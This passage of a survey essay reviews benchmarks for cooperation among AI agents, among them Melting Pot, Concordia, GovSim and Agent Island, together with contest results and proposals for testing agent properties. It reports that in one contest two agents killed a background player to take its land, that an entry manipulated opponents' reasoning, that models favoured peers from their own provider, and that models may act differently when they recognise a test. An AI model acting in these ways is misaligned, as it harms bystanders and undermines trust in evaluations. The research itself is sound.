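In a two-player zero-sum game, this average approaches an equilibrium. If each side's average regret is below a small amount ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy. The upper bound on average regret falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it. Zinkevich and colleagues ran two billion rounds of a simplified version of poker in under 14 days on four processors. In that version, the strongest possible opponent could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand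 from the resulting strategy, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who folds every hand.

Dafoe and colleagues gave DeepRole as an example of this method helping in mixed-motive games. DeepRole plays Avalon, in which two of the five players are secretly spies and the others have to work out whom to trust before sending people on missions. Bets in poker are public, but spies sabotage missions in secret, so Serrino and colleagues added a deduction step. If two players go on a mission and it fails, at least one of them must be a spy, so DeepRole rules out every assignment of roles in which both are loyal. The full game was too large to search, so they also adapted an approach from poker and trained 45 neural networks to estimate the value of positions partway through. They could still use the regret calculation, but with more than two players it isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium,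 so they had to judge DeepRole by its results against other programs and people.

However, Avalon isn't a very good example of mixed motives, because its players belong to two opposed teams, and everyone on a team wins or loses together. The hard part is finding out who is on which team. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) used this structure to convert versions of Avalon with up to six players into zero-sum games, and solved several of them exactly with a later form of counterfactual regret minimization. The method may have succeeded there partly because so much of the zero-sum structure remained.

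Diplomacy, the game that Kraus had used in the 1990s, is a harder test. Only one of its seven players can win outright, but hardly anyone wins without help. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) worked on a version without talking. They first trained a program to imitate people, using 46,148 recorded games. On each turn, the program used the regret rule to choose among the moves that a person would be most likely to make, assuming that everyone would play like a person afterwards. It became a strong player, but the rule needed a model of human behaviour. Diplomacy is also formally zero-sum, because the players compete for shares of a fixed total, although it requires much more cooperation than two-player poker.

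With seven players, the theory guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player could have done better on average by committing to one fixed strategy from the start. This guarantee is weak. In a small game that Gibson gives, a player in such an equilibrium can spend a quarter of the time choosing an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does.

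Gibson also proved that, under certain conditions, counterfactual regret minimization eventually stops using strictly dominated actions, even in games that aren't zero-sum. This helps explain why it works in three-player poker, where Gibson's program won the 2012 computer championship. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the method reliably learns to avoid cooperating.

### Stating the problem exactly

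Repeating the dilemma doesn't fix this, as Shoham and colleagues pointed out. Suppose two players have cooperated for 100 rounds and have 300 points each. The regret calculation compares this with the 500 points that a player would have got by defecting against the same 100 moves. But the other player would not have made the same moves. Against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, a player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The calculation leaves out how a player's actions teach the other player to respond. A program that minimizes this kind of regret will therefore learn to defect in a game where two players could do much better by cooperating.

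Shoham and colleagues used examples like this to argue that the field's goals were unclear. They found five different goals in research on multi-agent learning: computing properties of a game, such as its equilibria; describing how people or animals learn; finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another; designing a team of controllers with a common goal; and designing an agent that earns a high reward among others with their own goals. Researchers often left their goal unstated or mixed several together, which made results hard to compare. For example, a program that always defects is a good way to compute the equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma but a bad design for an agent that will play against tit-for-tat.

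For the last goal, they described a standard from their own work. The designer specifies a class of opponents. The agent should get close to the best possible payoff against those opponents, never do much worse against any other opponent than the payoff it could have guaranteed itself, and do well with copies of itself. In the meeting game, an agent that meets this standard would learn to go south with a partner who always goes south. It would average close to 2/3 or more with any partner, and two copies of it would find a way to meet. This again gives a mixed-motive game a measure of success, although the designer has to decide which partners belong in the class.

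Their demand for explicit goals is one of the best arguments for clean environments, because it is hard to build such an environment without deciding what counts as success. But some important problems may not fit in one. Stone (2007) replied in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that game theory can't usefully frame all of multi-agent learning. The lobster dispute supports Stone's point, because a standard that begins with a list of players and their payoffs doesn't help people who are arguing about who should be on the list.

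### Looking where the light is good

Critics of clean environments think that much AI research is done on problems that are easy to study, rather than on those that matter most. Dafoe and colleagues' point about tractability was a mild version of this criticism.

The charge is fair when researchers assume that whatever they find in a clean environment must also be true in ill-specified social settings. But people can learn something about the world from a simplified model in at least three ways.

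Clean environments can provide counterexamples to general claims. In the apple-gathering game of Perolat and colleagues, agents became better at harvesting and the group ended up with fewer apples. This one game is enough to refute the claim that a group always benefits when its members become more skilful, and it doesn't need to resemble a real orchard to do so.

A model can also isolate a mechanism that depends on only a few assumptions. In GovSim's lake, an agent is tempted to catch an eleventh ton because it keeps the gain while the whole group shares the loss. People can check whether a real fishery has those features. The control that clean environments allow is most useful for testing whether the temptation remains when the growth rate or the number of agents changes.

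The third way is for the benchmark to take its answers from the world. For about three decades, researchers have competed to predict protein structures, and the organizers compare the predictions with structures measured in laboratories. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the 2024 Nobel Prize for this work the first for research driven by benchmarks. A program that does well in that contest has been right about real proteins, whereas an agent that does well in GovSim has shown only that it can manage a simulated lake under scoring rules written by GovSim's designers.

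Simplified models are least reliable when the result depends on something they leave out, and poker shows how hard this can be to detect. Zinkevich and colleagues studied a two-player game with just under 10¹⁸ states, which they reduced to about 1.65 × 10¹² by grouping similar hands. Their figure of 2.2 thousandths of a bet applies only to the smaller game. An opponent who could distinguish hands within a group might win much more, and the researchers could not calculate how much, even though they knew every rule of the full game and exactly what they had left out. Researchers who simplify a fishing dispute know much less about what is missing.

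Failure in a clean environment is more informative than success. If an agent empties GovSim's lake of fish even though it knows the growth rule, people have good reason to worry about giving it a real fishery. An agent that keeps the lake stocked has given much weaker evidence that it could manage a real fishery.

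## The case for building social conflict into benchmarks

An agent might keep GovSim's lake stocked only because the other four agents happen to fish in a way that suits it. Researchers can check this without studying a real fishery. They can use the same simulated lake and change the other agents, for example by adding one that breaks every promise. If the agent still does well, they have some evidence that its success doesn't depend on particular partners, and anyone can rerun the test to check the result.

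People who hold the third view therefore think tests can be both measurable and social. They would still score agents, but in many unfamiliar social situations, including ones in which interests conflict. The best-known attempts are Melting Pot, whose agents move around small two-dimensional worlds, and Concordia, whose agents interact in ordinary language. Both have led to public contests, which give some evidence of how well the idea works.

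### Keeping the game and changing the company

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, wanted to give multi-agent research something that image recognition already had, a standard test on material that the program has never seen. A new test for a single agent takes about as much work as a new computer game. New tests for several agents are cheaper, because each player is part of the other players' environment, and replacing some of them creates a new problem. A Melting Pot test works as follows:

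1. Researchers choose a substrate, which is the map, the objects on it and the rules. In Clean Up, for example, players divide their time between harvesting berries and cleaning a river, much as in the small pollution game that Hao and colleagues used.
2. They train a group of agents, the focal population, on this substrate. They can use any method.
3. The benchmark's designers separately train a background population, which the focal agents never meet in training.
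4. The designers fill some of the places in the game with focal agents and the rest with background players. The substrate and the background population together make up a scenario. The focal agents can't do any further training at this stage.
5. The score is the average reward of the focal agents. The designers rescale it so that 0 is usually what an agent gets by acting at random, and 1 is usually what an agent gets after training on that very scenario.

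The designers give background players particular habits by rewarding them for certain events, and sometimes combine several habits with a little code. One background player in Clean Up cleans only when others are cleaning.

Leibo and colleagues explain why they test agents in different mixtures with the example of a self-driving car company. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they need to drive well in both cases. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background players, and the test is whether they keep cooperating with a few strangers present. In visitor mode, the background players are the majority, and a focal agent may have to notice and follow their conventions. A further mode, universalization, fills every place with copies of one agent. If that agent has learned to harvest while others clean the river,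 all the copies harvest and the river stays dirty.

The first results support building social conflict into benchmarks. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own rewards and others on rewards shared by the whole group. In some games, two kinds of agent with shared rewards did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but came closer to random play when they met strangers. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Training scores alone would not have revealed this weakness. In Clean Up, however, only agents with shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random.

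These tests pair agents with strangers in a familiar game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a later version of the suite, compares mixing the two populations to people from different cultures immigrating to the same place, and assumes that the agents already know the place. In the lobster fishery, this would mean having new neighbours under the existing laws.

### What won the Melting Pot contest

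*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition held in 2023 that used four substrates, including Clean Up and a game about dividing territory. In the final phase, 23 teams competed on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight of them beat the best earlier program that the organizers used as a baseline.

The winning entry used hand-written rules and no learning. Its designers wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate, including ways to tell focal agents from background players, avoid attacks and find short routes, and kept adjusting them after watching how they performed. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked because the games were easy for people to understand. The held-out scenarios also resembled the public ones more than the organizers had expected. For ten days, teams could get scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and revise their agents, so the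 scenarios were only partly held out.

More worryingly, many of the high-scoring teams left the background players badly off. In one video, two focal agents kill the only background player and then peacefully share the territory. The two agents cooperated with each other, and the scoring formula rewarded them because it counted the land they gained but not the harm to the background player.

The organizers had defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. For simplicity, they measured social welfare as the sum of everyone's rewards, though they acknowledged that other measures were appealing. But they ranked teams only on the focal agents' rewards. They relied on having chosen scenarios in which an agent could do well for itself and for others, but the ranking didn't require it to do both. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues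 had suggested measuring the effect on background players as a secondary metric. After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues concluded that using several measures of welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour.

This mistake is fixable, and the organizers found it because they had recordings of every team in the same scenarios. It also shows that adding strangers to a benchmark doesn't test how agents treat them unless the score includes the strangers too.

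### Inferring abilities from scores

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the top entries had won by cooperating. The contest's organizers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to demand, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. Some of the 16 labels always occurred together, which left 13 distinct ones. Tešić and colleagues kept the seven that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder.

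They then built a statistical model of each entry. It has a number between 0 and 1 for each of the seven abilities, with θ*ⱼ* for the ability that meets demand *j*, and another, the base chance ρ, for how well the entry does when a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each demand, using θ*ⱼ* if the scenario has that demand and ρ if it doesn't. Because the numbers are multiplied, one strong ability can't make up for a missing one.

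Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95, a reciprocity of 0.8 and a forgiveness of 0.5. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity and forgiveness, its expected score is 0.95⁵ × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.31. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, it is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. Tešić and colleagues knew the scores and the demands but had to estimate the abilities. They first treated every level of each ability as equally likely, then calculated which levels best accounted for the entry's actual scores. If an entry does much worse when a scenario demands reciprocity, its estimated reciprocity falls.

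Higher-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances, meaning they were more likely to do well where the demands were absent. Some lower-scoring entries showed more reciprocity or followed conventions better than some of the leaders. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. This applied to the hand-written winner and to several entries that had learned their behaviour.

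The finding fits what Trivedi and colleagues saw in the videos, but it depends heavily on the labels. Scores didn't fall when the six discarded demands were present, so either those scenarios were easy for other reasons or the labels were poor. A scenario with none of the seven chosen demands might still have had one of the six discarded ones, and so may have needed some cooperation. Some demands occurred in only a few scenarios, and for several entries the labels predicted scores badly. Tešić and colleagues left the worst-predicted entries out of their comparison of abilities. Their analysis is good evidence that the overall ranking was not a ranking of cooperativeness, but weaker evidence about how forgiving any particular entry was.

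### A game without rewards

The organizers' next contest, in 2024, used Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol with the same separation of substrate from background population and the same resident and visitor modes. Each agent states in ordinary language what it wants to do. A program called the game master then determines what happens and tells the agents what they observe.

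Formally, a Concordia substrate is a partially observable stochastic game without rewards, *E* = ⟨*S*, *O*, *A*, *p*⟩. *S* is the set of possible world states, *O* covers what the players can observe, and *A* what they can do. The function *p* gives the probability of each possible next state and set of observations, given the current state and everyone's actions. The game is partially observable because players don't see the whole state, and stochastic because the same actions can have different results.

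A Melting Pot substrate also has a function that gives each player a reward. Concordia leaves this function out, so its designers can describe what can happen in a village or a pub without deciding how much each outcome is worth to each player. They make their judgement separately, by classifying the players' strategies in advance as cooperative or non-cooperative.

A scenario, *G* = ⟨*E*, ρ, *m*⟩, combines a substrate *E* with a background strategy ρ and a mode *m*. (This ρ is unrelated to the base chance.) The background strategy might be naive altruism, or cooperating only if others do. When an agent with strategy π joins the scenario, its score *s*(*G*, π) is based on the share of all players, including the background ones, who play jointly cooperative strategies.

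Entrants had to design their agents without knowing which situations or partners the agents would meet, so the agents had to work out what cooperating meant in each situation. This reproduces part of what makes social settings difficult. The problem is ill-specified for the agent but not for the benchmark's designers, who have already decided what counts as cooperating.

### A strike, step by step

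One of the contest's five substrates is a labour dispute. Workers choose whether to strike or keep working. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but those who stay at work keep earning in the meantime. Smith and colleagues describe the game in words. To put numbers on it, suppose there are five workers and four days, and the wage is 2 coins a day. If at least four workers strike on the first day, the boss raises the wage to 5 for the other three days, and everyone works. Otherwise the wage stays at 2. Strikers earn nothing on the first day. One worker's earnings over the four days then depend on what the others do:

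| Other workers who strike | This worker strikes | This worker stays at work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 or fewer | 6 | 8 |

The better choice here depends on what the others do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. A worker does better by striking if exactly three others strike, and worse otherwise.

In a resident scenario, four copies of the tested agent might work alongside one background player who never strikes. If the copies all strike, they get 15 each and the background player gets 17. If they refuse to strike unless everyone does, all five workers get 8 each.

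In a visitor scenario, the tested agent might join three background workers who will strike and one who won't. It gets 15 by striking and 8 by staying at work. Striking also raises the share of workers who cooperate from three-fifths to four-fifths, so it improves both the agent's earnings and the protocol's score. But if all four background workers will strike, the agent gets 17 by staying at work and only 15 by striking, although striking still raises the share of cooperators.

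This difference matters because the contest scored agents on their average returns, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* had announced, and not on the share of cooperators. A language model converted the outcome of each game into a number for each agent, and the organizers used these numbers to calculate Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. Smith and colleagues tried to keep the two measures aligned by designing most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains. Whether free riding ever raised an agent's score therefore depended on how well the designers had anticipated what agents might do, as it had in the Melting Pot contest.

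### Deciding in advance what counts as cooperative

The strike also affects the boss. If all five workers strike, they earn 35 coins more in total than if nobody does, but the boss pays those 35 coins and also loses a day's work. So if welfare is the sum of everyone's coins, as in the Melting Pot contest, the strike doesn't improve it. To call the strike an improvement, one would have to argue that a coin is worth more to a worker than to the boss, and such comparisons of people's welfare are notoriously difficult.

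Concordia's designers avoid comparing welfare between people by labelling strategies before the game starts. They label striking as cooperative and staying at work while others strike as uncooperative. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that knowing in advance what counts as cooperative lets them sidestep the well-known problems with such comparisons.

This is reasonable when almost everyone would choose the same labels. In another of the contest's substrates, friends choose which pub to go to, and few people would object to calling it cooperative when they compromise and go to the same one. But the boss might well object to the labels in the strike. In Nova Scotia, commercial fishers could say that cooperating means keeping to a common season, while the Sipekne'katik First Nation could say that it means respecting the treaty right. A designer who labels out-of-season fishing as cooperative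 or uncooperative therefore takes a side in that dispute.

In the game without rewards, the labels aren't part of the substrate, so researchers could score the same runs twice, once with each side's labels, and look for agents that do well on both. This wouldn't settle the dispute, but it would show when an agent's good score depends on whose labels the designers used.

### What the Concordia contest found

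The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible in each scenario and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline program called the "rational" agent. Results varied greatly between scenarios, with an average close to 0.9 in one.

Rankings also depended on which agents were playing. MegaMind, an entry that chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, had the highest rating in the first stage. In the final, where the leading agents played one another, it came last of six, behind the rational agent. The winner had been fourth in the first stage. Its designers had instructed it to look for common ground with the other agents while still considering its own expected profit.

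Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in the development scenarios than in the 14 held-out ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore reflect overfitting to the scenarios teams could practise on, rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate.

All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and teams could write only the code around it, such as a memory or a procedure for weighing options. This stopped rich teams from buying an advantage and made designs easier to compare. But the model sometimes failed to produce anything relevant, so some low scores may have had little to do with cooperation. Participants also complained that the organizers had upset earlier comparisons by changing the evaluation model partway through. That model helped to run the simulated world and mark the results, so replacing it changed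 the test.

Smith and colleagues also found that agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the benchmark tests the abilities it is supposed to, but it's hard to be sure with so few substrates. For example, every substrate except the one about haggling over fruit has the persuasion label, so persuasion may seem hard partly because haggling is easy.

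The figure of 0.426 is very weak evidence about current models. Results from simpler games suggest that their behaviour varies a great deal. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that trained a model accounted for more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning capacity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) describes experiments in which recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas.

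*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports another experiment, in which Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated at similar rates, between 52 and 57 percent. The partner made a far bigger difference than the model did, with the three models cooperating 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. This supports the main idea behind Melting Pot and Concordia, because a test with only one kind of partner could have made the same models look very cooperative or very uncooperative.

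### When a ranking rewards harm

Contests create another difficulty because ranking entrants can give them a reason to harm each other that was not in the original game. Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University explained this in July 2026 in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose entrant A has 300 points and entrant B has 310, and A can give up 1 point to make B lose 20. If every point earns a dollar, A has no reason to do this. If the prize goes to whoever ranks first, A should do it, because A then wins by 299 to 290.

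The danger is greatest when few entrants have a chance of winning. When there are only two entrants, ranking them makes any game zero-sum. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is fairly small in ordinary prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, but that richer games may offer many more. Concordia's final had six agents in open-ended games, so it seems a likely place for spite. One team described its entry as manipulating opponents' reasoning in "a zero-sum competitive environment", even though the contest was about mutual gains.

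Oesterheld's solution is to divide the entrants into two groups. Entrants play only against the other group, and the organizers rank each group separately, so nobody can improve their position by harming an opponent. This produces less information, because with 40 entrants, each meets 20 opponents instead of 39. Someone else could also combine the two lists into a single ranking, and if people cared about that ranking, entrants could again gain by harming their opponents.

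Splitting the entrants would not have protected the background player in the Melting Pot contest. Teams played against the designers' background players, not one another, so they had no rivals in the game to harm. The two focal agents killed a player whose losses didn't affect the score and took its land. To discourage this, organizers would have to include background players' rewards in the score, as well as remove the incentive for spite wherever entrants meet.

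### Newer suites and human players

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) is a suite of twenty environments based on research about "coopetition", in which firms cooperate to create something valuable and compete over how to divide it. The software separates a firm's payoff from the learning program's reward, so researchers can keep a business situation fixed and change how much each agent cares about the others.

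Pant and Yu calibrated four of the environments to real cases, including the alliance between Renault and Nissan and a joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels. They report validation scores of 82 to 98 percent. These environments are more closely linked to real events than Melting Pot is. However, the firms and payoff formulas are fixed in advance, and each action is a single number. Few of the arguments in Nova Scotia would fit on a scale from less to more cooperation. Pant and Yu tested only algorithms as agents.

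*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game modelled on the television programme *Survivor*. Seven language models talk in private, make speeches and vote one another out over five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two, so a player who betrays everyone on the way to the final may lose there. Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first by a wide margin, with an estimated skill of 5.64 against 3.10 for GPT-5.2. In Murphy's scoring model, a player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of all players, so GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5.2 about 64 percent of the time in a two-player game.

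Models can eventually solve every task in a fixed set, so Murphy chose a game with one winner, where a better model could always overtake the leader. The serious drawback for measuring cooperation is that the ranking can't show whether models in general are becoming better or worse partners. Seven equally skilled players each win a seventh of the time, whether they keep their promises or break them all.

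The published records of the games are more useful for that. For example, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider than other providers' models were, even though the players had anonymous names. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models, and Murphy found no clear effect for Anthropic's. This favoritism resembles the in-group cooperation in the Melting Pot contest, though nothing was at stake in these games.

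Agent Island and the two contests had no human players, but *Cooperate to Compete*, a study presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, did. Its players negotiate in private while racing to complete secret objectives, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. People accepted deals without making a counteroffer 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent for the average AI agent. The most successful people also kept their agreements significantly less often than the most successful model. An agent tested only against other AI agents may therefore have had an easier time than it would have with people.

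## The case for testing agents' properties instead of whole scenarios

When an agent empties a lake or loses a strike, its score doesn't show why. It may have broken its promises, misjudged its partners or miscalculated. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli proposed testing the properties behind such failures one at a time. Tilli thinks another round of the prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to help researchers predict how advanced agents will behave in the real world, and doubts that researchers could interpret the results of much more complex scenarios. The proposal therefore challenges Concordia as well as GovSim. *CoopEval* (2026), a newer benchmark, still tests language-model agents in social dilemmas.

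### Four objections to simulated dilemmas

Tilli thinks most of these games are too simple for their results to generalize. GovSim's early results suggest that they may not even generalize to another simple game. Besides the lake, Piatti and colleagues built a pasture that shepherds share and a river that factories pollute, with the same arithmetic in all three. In 2024, they ran each model five times in each scenario. The share of runs in which the resource lasted all year varied widely:

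| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% |

Someone who tested GPT-4-turbo only in the lake scenario would have thought it an excellent manager of shared resources, but its pastures all failed after two months. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake was easier because agents had to think about only fish, rather than both grass and sheep.

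A different problem with complex scenarios is that general reasoning ability may explain the scores. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, Garcia and colleagues re-examined a benchmark in which several agents negotiate. In many of its scenarios, a single agent could do about as well as a group of negotiators. A high score there may show that a model can find a good deal without showing that it can reach one with other agents.

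Small changes of wording can also alter what an agent does. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested three models on four games, set each game in five social contexts, and ran every combination 300 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 5 points each and two defectors got 3 each, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 2. GPT-4 mostly defected in that game when the players were chief executives, diplomats or colleagues. When they were friends, it always cooperated in all four games.

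However, the contexts differed in more than wording. Lorè and Heydari told the chief executives to seek the largest profit for their firms, and told the friends to choose whatever was best for the friendship and their own values. An agent that follows its instructions should treat these as different games, even if the points are the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* gives a cleaner example. It replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up, but kept the mathematics. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents lasted one month at the lake and all twelve months in the house. Agents sometimes discussed taking turns in the house, as people do with chores, but never at the lake.

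Newer models can be just as sensitive. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery where agents write laws and vote on them. Rehm put a law that permanently removes one member from the group to the vote 5,760 times, varying the model, the state of the lake, the member to be removed and a short note at the end of the prompt. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal 34 percent of the time without a note. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. These notes, too, affect what an agent is supposed to want. Some results are less fragile. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models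 did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and badly at coordination, and that these patterns survived robustness checks.

An agent can also cooperate by mistake. Lorè and Heydari asked LLaMa-2 to explain why it had cooperated with a friend in the prisoner's dilemma. It gave 5 points as the highest possible score, then mentioned the 10 points it could get by defecting, and concluded that cooperating would earn it more. That is false whatever the friend does, but anyone counting choices would have recorded a cooperative agent. Tilli worries that such results will falsely reassure people. Bad arithmetic can also make an agent look hostile. GPT-3.5 often defected in a game where cooperating was better for both players, and once justified this by treating 2 points as more than 3.

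This objection is probably somewhat weaker now. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that a recent model with only 14 billion parameters could sustain GovSim's resources, which only the largest models could do in 2024. But calculating a sustainable catch doesn't make an agent good at dealing with others. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that models responded less than people do to others' actions and didn't distinguish between meeting the same neighbours repeatedly and meeting strangers.

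Finally, a model may recognize a test and change its behaviour. Tilli cites several papers from 2024 and 2025 on this, and thinks the risk is greatest when a scenario looks nothing like the work that models usually do. Few users ask a model to play a fisherman who shares a lake with four other people, as GovSim's prompt does. Models have also probably read about the prisoner's dilemma in training. Lorè and Heydari's prompts didn't name the games, but GPT-4 tended to describe all of them as prisoner's dilemmas, even though some weren't. A model can recognize a textbook game without suspecting that it is being tested, however, and neither experiment measured how often models suspected this.

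### From a property to an outcome

Tilli's alternative is to find out how a property of agents affects what happens when they interact, then measure how far a particular agent has that property. If both steps work, researchers can predict how the agent will behave among other agents, and designers and regulators can act on the prediction.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is an unusually neat example. The threshold from earlier, that each player must value the next round at least half as much as the current one, completes the first step. For the second, researchers could offer an agent many choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. If the agent values the next round only 0.3 times as much as the current one, the prospect of retaliation won't keep it cooperating. If it values the next round 0.9 times as much, retaliation can work, but two such agents may still defect forever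 if each expects the other to. So the prediction also depends on what the agents assume about each other, which is a separate property.

Tilli lists 27 properties drawn from a 2025 workshop and groups them into five clusters. The table gives one property from each cluster, with a question a researcher might ask about an agent in a fishery.

| Cluster | Property | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Altruism | Will it catch less so that others can catch more? |
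| Modelling itself and others | Trustworthiness assessment | Can it tell which neighbours will keep to a quota? |
| Communication and commitments | Trustworthiness | Does it keep a promise about its catch when breaking it would pay? |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Third-party sanctioning | Will it help to penalize someone who overfishes? |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Pareto improvements | Does it look for changes that help someone and harm no one? |

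Tilli doesn't claim that more of a property is always better. An agent good at persuasion could help settle a dispute or talk a fisher into a bad deal. Tilli also separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent may be able to deceive without being inclined to. Measuring tendencies may be less useful at present than measuring capabilities, because current tendencies come mostly from training models to be helpful and harmless, and developers may train future agents for other purposes.

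Tešić and colleagues inferred agents' abilities from their Melting Pot scores, whereas Tilli would measure each ability directly with many different tasks. This should make it easier to rule out other explanations for a result, such as poor arithmetic. Short tasks may also be easier to disguise. For example, a researcher could check whether an agent keeps a promise while it schedules deliveries, without mentioning a lake.

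The effects of wording are harder to escape. Rehm's ballots already test something close to a single property, the willingness to sacrifice something for the group, and one sentence moved the result by almost 90 percentage points. Researchers could report the range across many wordings, but a range from 2.5 to 91 percent wouldn't help someone predict what an agent will do under its owner's instructions.

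### "What if everybody did that?"

Tilli's example of the first step comes from GovSim. Piatti and colleagues thought many models emptied the lake because they failed to work out how greedy catches would affect the group in the long term. So they tried universalization, which means asking what would happen if everybody did the same. An agent that wants to catch 20 tons from a full lake would notice that five such agents would catch all 100 tons.

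To test this, they told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that if everyone fished more than a certain number of tons, the lake's fish population would shrink the next month. Across the models and the three scenarios, groups lasted four months longer on average. At the lake, groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents went from lasting one month to lasting the full twelve, and *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* later found the same improvement with GPT-4o-mini. But the benefit was uneven. Llama 3 70B groups also went from one month to twelve at the lake, but their pastures still failed after one.

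The added sentence also prompted agents to think about everybody and gave them the sustainable limit, which GovSim's software had already calculated. An agent could stay below that number without considering anyone else. Silverio and colleagues confirmed that the sentence helps, but further analysis suggested that most of the improvement came from the number rather than the principle. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

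The number may matter less for newer models. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, varied how abstract the prompts were and found that explicit limits helped older models greatly, while newer models were better at handling implied limits.

So the original experiment is good evidence that telling agents the limit helps, but much weaker evidence that universalization does. To separate the two, researchers could compare groups that get the principle, the limit, both or neither. They would still have to carry out the second step, perhaps by counting how often an agent universalizes without being told to when it shares a printer or waters a garden in a drought.

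This weakens Tilli's example but not necessarily the proposal. Researchers discovered the confusion by asking what had caused the improvement, which is what Tilli wants them to do. Someone who only wanted a high GovSim score would have had little reason to ask.

### Predicting a group from its members

Even a well-measured property may not predict what happens in a group, but Piatti and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence that it can. They gave each model four sets of 150 problems to solve alone, then compared its accuracy with how long its groups lasted. The best predictor was how often a model chose a sustainable catch, which accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. Understanding the simulation's rules accounted for 69 percent. Calculating the sustainable limit accounted for 76 percent when the problem stated that everyone would catch the same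 amount, and 82 percent when the model had to estimate what others would do.

These figures are less impressive than they look. A strong model tends to do well on all four tests, so the results can't show which skill matters. Most models' groups also lasted little more than a month, so the relationship depends heavily on the few that did better. Even the best models chose the sustainable catch at most 30 percent of the time when tested alone, yet groups of GPT-4o agents got through the year in just over half their runs. Talking probably helped, since the better models overused the resource more when Piatti and colleagues prevented them from communicating. The tests ranked models well but would have greatly understated what groups could do.

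Groups that mix models are harder to predict than groups of a single model. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, five copies of DeepSeek-V3 and five copies of GPT-4-turbo each sustained the lake for twelve months with almost perfect efficiency. When a GPT-4o-mini agent replaced one member of each group, the DeepSeek group still lasted twelve months, but the GPT-4-turbo group lasted an average of 3.7 months.

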